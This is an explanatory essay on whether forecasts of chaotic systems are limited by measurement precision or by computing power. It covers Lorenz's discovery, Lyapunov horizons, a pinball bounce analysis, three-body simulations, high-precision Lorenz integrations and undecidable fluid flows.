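# Is the Forecasting of Chaotic Systems Limited by Measurement or by Computing Power?

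## What does it mean to forecast a chaotic system?

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but states that start close together move apart exponentially fast on average. The atmosphere is the usual example, and others include a damped pendulum under a periodic push, three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and some orbits in the asteroid belt. A forecaster who knows the system's present state almost perfectly can predict it well for a while, but the small initial error grows until the forecast is useless.

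Forecasts of a chaotic system stay accurate for only a limited time, and the usual explanation is that nobody can measure the system's present state exactly. If that is right, a forecaster who already has the correct equations and a fast enough computer gains little from more intelligence or computing power, since neither supplies the missing measurements. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses similar reasoning to argue that chaos would limit what even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could predict. If the explanation is wrong, or holds only for some systems, more computing power or better theory may still extend forecasts.

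### States, rules and horizons

The state of a system is the list of numbers from which its rules determine what happens next. For a swinging pendulum, two numbers are enough, its angle and its speed. For the atmosphere, the list includes temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at every point. Mathematicians picture a state as a point in a "state space" with one dimension for each number, and they call the path the point traces over time a trajectory.

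Rules are deterministic if each state has exactly one possible future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), determinism is a weaker property than predictability, and much of the confusion about chaos comes from equating the two. Predictability concerns what someone with imperfect information can work out from the rules.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz illustrated chaos with a rule simple enough to run by hand. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the result exceeds 1, subtracts it from 2. Starting from 0.310, the first step gives 0.620. Starting from 0.311, it gives 0.622, so the gap has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002. The gap doubles again at each of the next seven steps, after which the two sequences stand at 0.640 and 0.384, about a quarter of the full range apart. From then on the gap rises and falls, and one sequence cannot be used to predict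 the other, even though the rule involves no randomness.

The doubling stretches the distance between neighbours, and the subtraction folds the numbers back into their original range. Chaos requires both stretching and folding. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 also drives neighbours apart, but the numbers grow without limit and never return near where they began, so the process isn't considered chaotic.

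The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which a small error grows. Small errors grow on average if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative, but the rate can vary from step to step. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an error grows by factors of 4 and 3, shrinks to a third, then grows by 4 and 2. After five steps it is 32 times larger, as if it had doubled every step, although it doubled only in the last one. If a forecaster starts just before the shrinking step, the error will grow less over the remaining steps than the average rate implies. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on one definition of chaos. The definition scientists favour most, a positive Lyapunov exponent, strictly applies only to infinitely small errors, whereas real forecasts start with errors of finite size.

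Forecast errors cannot grow forever, because the system itself stays within bounds. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, explained that errors grow more slowly as they get larger and stop growing when the forecast is no closer to the truth than a realistic state picked at random. By then the forecast is already less accurate than the long-run average for the place and season, which lies in the middle of the possible outcomes and so typically misses by less than a random pick does. The forecast horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than this long-run average. Heninger and Johnson put it at about ten days for weather simulations, while Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives around two weeks as the average predictability of day-to-day weather, though this varies.

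### From Laplace's intelligence to Lorenz's printout

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of perfect prediction in 1814. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and can analyse all of it. To this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". His evidence came from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Halley's comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759, and observations confirmed his prediction. Laplace thought that a molecule of air moves as certainly as a planet, and that the only difference is our ignorance.

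Laplace did not expect people to reach this standard. He and his successors assumed only that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. The mathematician Henri Poincaré denied this in *Chance* (1908). Even if we knew the laws of nature completely, he argued, we could know the starting situation only approximately, and a small error there sometimes produces an enormous one later. His example was a cyclone. Meteorologists can see that the air is unstable and that a cyclone will form somewhere, but a tenth of a degree more or less at one point decides which districts it hits. Their observations, he wrote, were neither comprehensive nor precise enough to detect that tenth of a degree. A denser network of thermometers would make the observations more comprehensive, but not more precise.

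Some of Poincaré's other examples are not chaos in the modern sense. An error of a thousandth of an arcsecond in a minor planet's daily motion adds up linearly, to a degree in ten thousand years and a full circle in three or four million. In his example of gas molecules, the error grows exponentially. If one collision multiplies a small deviation by a large number A, then n collisions multiply it by A to the power n, and a molecule undergoes many collisions each second. Halving the initial error doubles the time a forecast lasts when the error grows linearly, but not when it grows exponentially.

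Poincaré's remarks had little effect on meteorology, and Lorenz, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, probably did not know his work. Around 1960 Lorenz was testing statistical forecasters' claim that linear formulas fitted to past weather would predict as well as solving the equations of motion. He needed artificial weather that never repeated itself, and he found it in a twelve-variable model that he ran on a desk-sized Royal McBee computer. According to Emanuel's *Edward Norton Lorenz* (2011), Lorenz wanted a closer look at one run in 1961, so he stopped the machine, typed in a row of numbers from an earlier printout, and restarted it. When he checked an hour later, the simulated weather looked nothing like the weather in the original run.

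The two runs differed because the computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, and Lorenz had typed in the printed values. He had first suspected a faulty vacuum tube. The American Physical Society gives the number as .506127, cut to .506, while a profile in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gives 0.785329, cut to 0.785. Both could be right, since he typed in twelve numbers. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints Lorenz's own account, in which the differences doubled about every four days of simulated time until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. That timing is consistent with the rounding, because an error of one part in a thousand grows as large as the value itself after about ten doublings, or forty days.

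Lorenz developed his famous three-variable model of heated fluid after this episode, while looking for the simplest equations with the same behaviour, although popular accounts often attach the story to that model. He published the equations in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963), along with a general argument that runs roughly as follows. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then nearly repeat its past. The weather, apart from its daily and yearly cycles, shows no sign of repeating. So small differences must grow, and Lorenz concluded that without exact knowledge of the present, forecasting far enough ahead is "impossible by any method".

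A forecast can be made by any method, including one that uses no physics. Lorenz pointed out that someone who didn't know his three equations could plot each peak of one variable against the next, find a neat curve, and forecast from it. The accuracy of the forecasts would still depend on how well the forecaster had observed the starting values.

Lorenz acknowledged two large gaps in the argument. He was unsure whether it applies to the real atmosphere, which is not obviously a finite deterministic system. The argument also gives no time scale, so the distant future might begin after "a few days or a few centuries". In the three-variable model, a smaller starting error always allows a longer forecast, but Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may not be true of flows with many scales of motion.

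### Four sources of error

An imperfect starting state is only one reason why forecasts fail. The table separates four, and lists what a forecaster can do about each.

| Source of error | Better measurement | More computing | Better scientific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting-state error:** the forecaster's starting state differs from the true one | Reduces it directly | Helps combine scattered observations into one estimate | Helps infer what the instruments missed |
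| **Model error:** the forecaster's equations or learned rules differ from the real ones | Supplies data to test and adjust the rules | Makes fuller rules affordable | Reduces it directly |
| **Numerical error:** the computer works with finite digits, time steps or a finite grid | No direct effect | Reduces it directly | Supplies better methods of solution |
| **Outside disturbance:** something beyond the modelled system acts on it | Can reveal the disturbance on its way | Makes room for a larger system | Identifies which outside influences matter |

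Lorenz's accident belongs in the first row, although people tend to remember it as a computer's rounding error. The machine ran the same program at the same precision both times, and only the numbers he typed were different. Rounding during the calculation is a separate error that occurs at every step, and chaos amplifies it too. Motter and Campbell explain that such calculations still mean something because, for a limited time, the computed trajectory stays close to the exact trajectory from a slightly different starting state. Mathematicians call this shadowing.

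Outside disturbance is the hardest of the four to define. Poincaré's example was a man who walks down a street on business and is killed when a roofer drops a tile. An observer who knew all about the man's affairs would not have predicted his death, because the roofer was not part of them. The forecaster can widen the system to include the roofer, so that the disturbance is no longer an outside one, but then has more to measure and model. For weather on Earth, changes in the Sun's activity are an outside disturbance.

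Laplace's intelligence avoids all four errors. Its system is the whole universe, so nothing lies outside it. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, divide its other powers into three: unlimited computation, knowledge of the true rules, and knowledge of the true starting state. They then imagine an apprentice who has the first two powers but lacks the third. Her observations are noisy, so her prediction of a single future fails when the system is chaotic.

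For that apprentice, measurement is plainly the only limit on forecasting. Real forecasters lack all three powers. Which shortage harms their forecasts most depends on the sizes of the errors, and Lorenz's theorem cannot settle that question.

### Losing the trajectory, keeping the statistics

Past the prediction horizon, a forecaster can no longer predict a system's trajectory but may still know a good deal about its average behavior. Poincaré compared this to life insurance. An insurance company's manager doesn't know when any particular client will die, but relies on averages and pays a dividend every year.

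Weather and climate are related in the same way. In 1975, Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, and climate as the statistics of many such states over a long period. He distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting how the statistics will change over time, for instance whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second is predicting how they would differ under a different condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. The second kind does not require knowing the order in which individual storms arrive, so losing the trajectory after a couple of weeks does not rule it out in principle.

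The statistics of a chaotic system are not always predictable either. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of some chaotic systems drift unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Lorenz considered whether the climate might stay in one regime for a very long time and then switch to another, with ice ages and the warm periods between them as the two regimes. He did not think the question could be answered with the models of the time. Even so, he remarked that a forecast of no new ice age within the next century is almost certain to be right.

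An ensemble forecast falls between predicting a single trajectory and predicting long-run statistics. It is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, each consistent with the observations. Lorenz suggested the method in the 1960s, and every leading weather centre now uses it. According to Palmer, a typical ensemble has about 50 members. Forecasters can be confident when the members stay close together, because the atmosphere is then in a predictable state, but not when they scatter. If 30% of the members produce rain in Washington tomorrow, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Disaster relief agencies set a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter before the storm arrives if the probability of an extreme event exceeds it.

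The apprentice with noisy observations runs many possible starting states forward with her perfect equations instead of predicting a single future. The resulting probabilities are as informative as her observations allow, but the method depends on her equations being right. Frigg and colleagues also tried it with slightly wrong equations, in a toy model of a fish population measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The wrong rule differed from the true rule by at most 0.005 in any one week. They started 1,024 points close together and ran them under both rules. The two sets of points overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but by eight weeks they had almost no overlap, and the wrong rule gave high probability to things that did not happen. This test used one starting point in a one-variable model, so it is little guide to how large the problem is for weather. But an ensemble that varies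 only the starting state cannot reveal this kind of error, because all its members use the same wrong equations.

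## How much further ahead does a more precise measurement let us see?

In a simple chaotic system, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely lengthens the forecast by the same amount of time, no matter how precise the original measurement was.

To see why, let δ be the starting-state error and Δ the largest error the forecaster will tolerate. In a time t, a small error grows on average by a factor of e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and e is about 2.72. The forecast is good until the time T when the error reaches the tolerance:

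δ e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing both sides by δ and taking natural logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the typical error from using the long-run average as the forecast, T is the forecast horizon. A forecaster who needs more accuracy than that sets a smaller Δ and gets a shorter T.

Dividing δ by ten adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T. In Lorenz's three-variable model, λ is about 0.906, so each extra correct digit adds about 2.5 time units. With a tolerance of 1, a starting-state error of a thousandth allows a forecast of 7.6 time units, and an error of a millionth allows 15.2. That doubling takes a thousandfold improvement in measurement, the next takes a millionfold improvement, and the one after that takes a trillionfold improvement.

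T depends much more strongly on λ than on δ, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, estimate it at about 5 million years for the solar system. One more digit of precision in the planets' positions would therefore add more than 11 million years to a forecast of their orbits.

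*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common rule of thumb that meaningful forecasts last no more than two or three Lyapunov times. By the formula, this holds only for rather poor measurements, with an error in the starting state between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerance. If the error is a millionth of the tolerance, the forecast lasts almost 14 Lyapunov times.

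Angelidis and colleagues also studied a case in which the forecaster hardly needs to compute anything. The logistic map is a chaotic rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Errors double at each step on average, so one decimal digit is worth about 3.3 steps. Unlike nearly all chaotic systems, this one has an exact formula that jumps straight to step n:

x_n = sin²(2^n arcsin √x_0)

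They proved that the formula gives essentially the same horizon as working through the steps one at a time. To predict n steps ahead, the formula multiplies the starting angle, arcsin √x_0, by 2^n, which multiplies any error in the angle by the same factor. Someone who knows the angle to 16 digits and wants the answer to two digits can predict about 46 steps ahead with either method.

### Running out of known digits

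A slightly simpler rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the point, shows what happens to the measured digits. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.10110 becomes 1.0110, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.0110. Each step removes the first digit after the point, so a forecaster who measured the first 20 binary digits has 19 left after one step and none after 20. From then on, the system's state depends entirely on digits the forecaster didn't measure.

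Robert Shaw argued in 1981 that physical systems with chaotic equations behave in the same way. They act as sources of information because they reveal details that were not in the starting data, and prediction ends when this new information has displaced the old. In the *Scientific American* article *Chaos*, Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues (1986) attributed the loss of the old information to folding, which brings distant states together and so erases what the forecaster knew about the large scale.

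Mathematicians measure the rate of this turnover with the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Suppose an observer divides the state space into small cells and records, at regular intervals, which cell the system is in. Trajectories that start in the same cell soon separate, so the same first entry can lead to many different records. The number of likely records grows roughly as e^(ht) over time t, and the entropy is the value that h approaches as the cells shrink. Dividing h by ln 2 converts it to bits per unit of time.

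Pesin's theorem connects this entropy to the growth of errors. A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state space, and some may be negative. The theorem equates the entropy with the sum of the positive exponents, under conditions that typical systems meet. In general, the entropy cannot exceed this sum. Lorenz's model has only one positive exponent, so its entropy is 0.906/ln 2, or about 1.3 bits per time unit. A decimal digit contains about 3.3 bits, which again gives 2.5 time units per digit.

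Boffetta and colleagues illustrate the result with a message to Mars. A sender on Earth wants a friend on Mars to follow a one-variable chaotic system within some tolerance. The friend receives the rule once, along with a starting value, and runs it on a computer until the error reaches the tolerance. The sender then has to transmit a new value. More precise values make the messages longer but less frequent, and the average over a long time is always λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time, however fast the computer on Mars is.

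Measurement takes more work when a system has several positive exponents. The largest exponent still sets how long a forecast lasts, but the forecaster has to reduce the error in every direction in which it grows. If a hundred directions stretch at the same rate, the forecaster needs a hundred more digits, one for each direction, to gain the time that a single digit adds in Lorenz's model.

### Where the formula breaks down

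Boffetta and colleagues call the horizon formula "too naive" for realistic systems. Because λ is an average, T is only a typical value, and individual forecasts may stay accurate for a longer or shorter time.

The formula also uses the same λ for errors of every size, although large and small errors can grow at different rates. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* deals with this by giving each size of error its own average growth rate, λ(δ), the finite-size Lyapunov exponent. The predictability time is then

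T = ∫ d(ln δ′)/λ(δ′), taken from δ to Δ

The forecaster splits the error's growth into small stages, calculates how long each stage takes at its own growth rate, and adds up the times. If the growth rate is the same at every error size, the sum reduces to the simple formula.

If small errors grow faster than large ones, each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by less than the simple formula implies. Suppose the growth rate is 1 for errors above a hundredth and 10 for errors below it. Every digit beyond the second then adds only 0.23 time units instead of 2.3. If the rate keeps rising fast enough as errors shrink, the times added by successive digits sum to a finite total, and no measurement can extend the forecast past it. Lorenz suspected that flows with many scales of motion, such as the atmosphere, behave like this.

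### Twelve bounces

Pinball has no such complication until the error is about as large as the obstacles, so it is a good test of the simple formula. Heninger (2023) analysed an idealised version in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks of radius R sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with gaps of length L between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces without losing speed. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as many bounces as possible.

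The ball usually approaches a disk somewhat off centre. Call the distance by which its line of travel misses the centre b. If the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, then b = R sin θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes the disk at a slightly different angle, and the difference is

dθ = db/(R cos θ)

A ball bounces off at the same angle it came in, so the two outgoing paths differ in direction by twice this amount, 2dθ. They run at least a distance L before reaching another disk, and end up at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least 2L/R times the old one.

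Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After N bounces it is at least 5^N times its starting size. An error of 10^-10 m, about the diameter of an atom, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it.

Twelve is a generous estimate because it uses the smallest possible factor, five. A collision at 60 degrees from head-on multiplies the error by ten. Heninger also left out any error in the ball's starting velocity, and including it would shorten the forecast further.

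In the horizon formula, λ is now at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A millionfold improvement in measurement therefore adds at most ln(1,000,000)/ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces. The table shows how many bounces different errors in the starting state take to grow to 2 cm at the minimum rate.

| Starting-state error | Bounces until the error is 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
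| 10^-10 m, the size of an atom | 11.9 |
| 1.6 × 10^-17 m, the quantum limit for the ball's centre | 21.6 |
| 1.6 × 10^-35 m, the Planck length | 47.4 |

### Is the size of an atom the limit?

Heninger claims that nobody, however intelligent, can predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the diameter of an atom. The more precisely an experimenter fixes an object's position, the less certain its momentum becomes, and the product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10^-34 joule-seconds.

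But momentum is mass times velocity, so the effect on the velocity of a heavy object is tiny. Measuring the centre of a steel pinball of about 80 grams to within 10^-10 metres makes its velocity uncertain by about 7 × 10^-24 metres per second, far too little to matter before the next bounce. The ball's centre is an average over nearly 10^24 atoms, so its position can be much more definite than any single atom's.

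Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the best compromise between the two uncertainties for colliding balls. Their formula gives a minimum uncertainty in b of 2√(ħl/mv), where l is the distance between collisions, m the mass and v the speed. For a 160-gram billiard ball moving at one metre per second, with a metre between collisions, they got 5.1 × 10^-17 m. For an 80-gram pinball at the same speed, with Heninger's 5 cm gap, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^-17 m. Heninger's limit is therefore about six million times too high.

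Physicists have already measured displacements much smaller than an atom. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, reflects laser light off 40-kilogram mirrors. According to MIT News, quantum noise in the detectors moves these mirrors by about 10^-20 m, and the LIGO team measured this movement. Measuring a mirror more precisely normally takes more light, which pushes the mirror harder and disturbs the next reading. Physicists call the best balance between these effects the standard quantum limit. *Quantum fluctuations can jiggle objects on the human scale* (Chu, 2020) describes how the team used correlations between the light and the mirror's position to measure more precisely than this limit allows.

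LIGO's precision doesn't show that anyone could measure a pinball as precisely. LIGO detects tiny changes in the positions of carefully isolated mirrors, which is easier than locating the centre of a rolling ball. A forecaster would also need to know the shapes of the ball and the disks to a similar precision, which is difficult because their surfaces consist of vibrating atoms. Heninger's figure of 10^-10 m may be optimistic for a real table, but it isn't a limit that follows from the uncertainty principle.

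The correction also extends the forecast by only about ten bounces, less than a factor of six million suggests. Heninger explains in an appendix why a quantum calculation would not do better. The calculation represents the ball as a small packet of waves, whose centre follows the ordinary path while its width grows at the ordinary chaotic rate. Starting with a narrower packet delays the spreading by those ten bounces, after which the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

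A LessWrong commenter on the essay asked whether a limit of 13, 120 or 1,200 bounces would have changed Heninger's conclusion. The two larger numbers are out of reach, since predicting even 120 bounces would require an initial error of about 10^-86 m, some fifty orders of magnitude below the Planck length. Improving the precision from an atom's width to the Planck length extends the prediction horizon from 12 to 47 bounces.

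The horizon is even shorter for billiards, since the balls travel further between collisions. In Albrecht and Phillips's example, each collision multiplies the error by about 70, and quantum uncertainty makes the outcome unpredictable after eight collisions. For air molecules, this happens before the first collision. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, estimates that a billiard ball with a position error of one Planck length has a completely uncertain direction after about 16 collisions. Palmer also recounts a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the ball's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions. Measuring the balls more precisely would not help in that case, because the electron is an outside disturbance.

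### Black holes and the Planck length

The Planck length, about 10^-35 m, is the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and gravity to fail. A photon with a wavelength short enough to reveal anything smaller would have so much energy that it would collapse into a black hole. A pinball forecast needs measurements this precise only if it extends to nearly 50 bounces, but forecasts of some three-body systems need them within the systems' natural lifetimes.

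Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 such systems, each with three equal masses released from rest at the corners of a different triangle. The bodies move around one another until one escapes permanently and leaves the other two as a pair. The team ran each simulation to that point, reversed all the velocities, and ran it again for the same length of time. Newton's laws work the same forward and backward in time, so an exact calculation would return to the original triangle. If a simulation failed to return, they tightened its numerical tolerance and tried again, from one part in a million down to one part in 10^70.

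At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the systems failed to return. Each additional digit of precision reduced the share of failures by only about 6.5%, so halving that share took about ten digits. At a precision of one part in 10^70, a little over 1% of the systems still failed.

These failures came from numerical errors, but a system amplifies errors in its starting positions in the same way. The share of systems that fail at a given tolerance is therefore roughly the share whose outcome depends on differences that small in the starting positions. Boekholt and colleagues applied this to three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about one parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10^51 Planck lengths. At a tolerance of one part in 10^51, their fitted curve gives a failure rate of up to 5%. To predict the outcome for those systems,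 an astronomer would need to measure the starting positions to within less than a Planck length.

The Planck length is, if anything, a lenient limit. Applied to one of these black holes, as for the pinball, the uncertainty principle gives a position uncertainty of more than 100,000 Planck lengths over the roughly 24,000 years the black hole takes to cross the system. But the astronomer loses only five or six digits of precision as a result, and the share of unpredictable systems rises from about 5% to about 7%.

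The starting conditions matter more. Bodies released from rest are a special case, and Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, gave the bodies varying amounts of angular momentum in 12 groups of 2,048 systems. A small amount lowered the unpredictable share to 3%, but larger amounts raised it, and it reached 30% when the bodies' speeds were in balance with their gravity. They had expected angular momentum to reduce chaos by keeping the bodies apart. In smaller systems, an error of one Planck length doesn't have to grow as much to match the size of the system, and the share was 37% for trios of asteroids and 49% for trios of dust grains.

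An average growth rate would have been a poor guide to individual systems in these simulations. Errors grew only linearly while one body was far from the other two, sometimes for a long time, then jumped when all three came close together again. Two systems with the same lifetime could therefore need very different precision.

Some starting positions also need far less precision than others close by. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) mapped the outcomes of 102,400 three-body simulations whose neighbouring starting positions differed by 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at that scale, regular regions lay among the chaotic ones. A tiny displacement of the starting position changes the outcome in a chaotic region but not in a regular one.

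All of these simulations leave out the rest of the universe. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart estimate that the pull of other bodies usually disturbs the three bodies by more than a Planck length. Even an astronomer with positions that precise would need to know about the surrounding stars before the last digits were useful.

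## If the starting state were known exactly, would computing power be the obstacle?

If a forecaster knew the starting state exactly and had the right equations, computing power would be only a minor obstacle in a smooth system with few variables. It would still be an enormous obstacle to forecasting the whole atmosphere down to its smallest eddies.

Even if the starting state were known exactly, numerical error would remain, and chaos amplifies a rounding error in the first step just as it amplifies a measurement error of the same size. The calculation therefore needs as many digits as the measurement would have needed, about 0.4 digits per unit of forecast time in Lorenz's three-variable model. But adding a digit to the numbers in a computer is easier than measuring an extra digit, which requires an instrument ten times more precise.

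### Four thousand digits

Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, started Lorenz's model from the point (1, 0, 0), which they knew exactly because they chose it. They used 420-digit arithmetic to follow the trajectory to time 1,000, by which point a small error in the starting state grows by a factor of about 10^388. Their results match the horizon formula's 2.5 time units per digit, so ordinary 16-digit computer arithmetic can follow the true trajectory until about time 40. In 1963, Lorenz computed with about six digits and published solutions up to time 60. By Kehlet and Logg's more careful estimate, his computer could not have followed the true trajectory past about time 25.

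Long simulations need a better method as well as more digits. Shorter time steps reduce the error in each step, but they require more steps and so more rounding, so below a certain length they make the result worse. Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, cite an estimate for a fourth-order method of the kind found in most textbooks. To reach time 1,000, the method would need steps of 10^-170 time units and about 3 × 10^160 years of computing.

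Liao and Wang instead used Taylor series with 3,500 terms, which are accurate over a much longer step. They reached time 10,000 in about nine days, then checked the result with more terms and digits. According to *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014), the Taylor method also confirmed Kehlet and Logg's solution, which came from an unrelated method.

Others have since made the calculation more efficient. Hristov, Hristova and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelizing multiple precision Taylor series method for integrating the Lorenz system*, reached time 7,000 on a cluster in Sofia. In *On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories* (2021), they varied the step length and reached 11,000. Qin and Liao (2023), in *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos*, noticed that the last digits become worthless as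 the error grows, so their program drops digits as it runs. This and better-chosen steps cut the nine-day calculation to 37 hours. Some of the speedup may have come from using a different supercomputer.

| Calculation | Time reached | Digits | Processors or cores | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Wang, three short runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Hristov and colleagues, fixed steps | 7,000 | 3,510 | 192 | 145 |
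| Liao and Wang, long run | 10,000 | 4,180 | 1,200 | 221 |
| Qin and Liao | 10,000 | 4,348, falling during the run | 1,200 | 37 |
| Hristov and colleagues, variable steps | 11,000 | 4,566 | 256 | 234 |

The growth in computing work follows from the method. Each step takes a number of multiplications proportional to the square of the number of Taylor terms. The number of terms, the number of digits and the number of steps all grow in proportion to the forecast time T. The work of multiplying two long numbers grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically with their length. The total work therefore grows roughly as T^4 to T^5. Liao and Wang's runs fit this estimate, since the run to T = 10,000 used between 20,000 and 70,000 times as much processor time as a run to T = 1,000.

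The next table compares this with the cost of measurement, in round numbers.

| Forecast time in Lorenz's model | Largest starting-state error allowed | Digits carried | Computing work, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-40 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10^-400 | 400 | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| 10,000 | 10^-4,000 | 4,000 | 10^8 to 10^10 |

A supercomputer can do the computing in the last row in a few days, but the measurement that row requires is impossible. Even a measurement precise to about 10^-62, the ratio of the Planck length to the width of the observable universe, would allow a forecast of only about 155 time units.

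Liao and Wang point to an obstacle that arises much earlier. Lorenz derived his model from a heated fluid, and the temperature of any fluid fluctuates slightly as its molecules move. For a cube of air ten kilometres on each side, they calculated a typical fluctuation of about 10^-19 of the temperature. They then ran the model from three starting states that differed by 10^-20, and the trajectories separated after time 51. They conclude that long trajectories are uncertain in nature, and that blaming imprecise instruments is a mistake. Their conclusion is too strong for classical physics, in which the molecules have definite positions and the temperature has a definite value at each moment. The fluctuations come from details that a three-variable model leaves out, so they are better described as model error.

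### When exact equations are hard to solve

Lorenz's equations are easy to solve partly because they are smooth. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (2010) explains how the difficulty depends on smoothness when the rules are quick to evaluate. If the rules are analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes them near every point, the computation needed for a fixed period grows only as a power of the number of digits required. Lorenz's equations are analytic, and so is Newton's law of gravity as long as the bodies don't collide.

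The weaker Lipschitz condition allows kinks in the rules and only limits how sharply they can change from one state to the next. Under this condition the problem can be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. A fast solution would settle the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. That problem was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

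The hard examples are artificial, since mathematicians build them by encoding a computation in the fine details of the rules. They show that a forecast can require an impractical amount of computing even when the starting state and the rules are known exactly, but they are little evidence that this is true of planets or pendulums.

### Questions no computer can answer

The binary doubling rule moves every digit of a number one place to the left. A more general rule could also rewrite a few digits next to the point, and shift left or right depending on those digits. The digits then work like the tape of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Cristopher Moore studied rules like this in 1990 and showed that a particle moving in three dimensions could carry them out.

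Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop. If a moving particle can simulate any machine, with the particle entering a certain region if and only if the machine stops, then no program can decide, for every exact starting point, whether the particle will ever enter that region.

Moore also asked whether a fluid could compute. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical example of one that can in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*. The fluid is ideal, meaning it has no viscosity, and it flows in a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry they adapted to the purpose. The flow is steady, meaning its velocity at each point never changes. The flow as a whole is therefore perfectly predictable, but the path of a speck drifting in it is undecidable.

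Later constructions removed some of the artificial features. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a construction in ordinary flat space, although the proof covers only disturbances that fade quickly with distance. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) adds viscosity. In *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), the changing flow itself does the computing, but the space may need as many as 10^35 dimensions.

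Undecidability does not prevent a forecast for a particular date. A forecaster who knows the exact starting state can compute the speck's path up to noon on Friday and check whether it is in the region then. Only questions without a time limit, such as whether the speck will ever arrive, are undecidable. Chaos does not imply undecidability. *Computing geometric Lorenz attractors with arbitrary precision* (2017) shows that, for a family of systems modelled on Lorenz's, a computer can calculate the long-run statistics to any desired precision.

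A fluid's equations can also break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by one of the company's internal AI systems, that smooth solutions of the standard equations for viscous fluids can develop a singularity in finite time. More computing cannot extend the smooth solution past that point. A real fluid consists of molecules, so the equations would stop describing it accurately before the singularity, and the forecaster's problem would be model error.

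### Are there any shortcuts?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after n steps than to work through all of them. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Wolfram conjectured that most systems are irreducible. His main examples were cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to simple rules.

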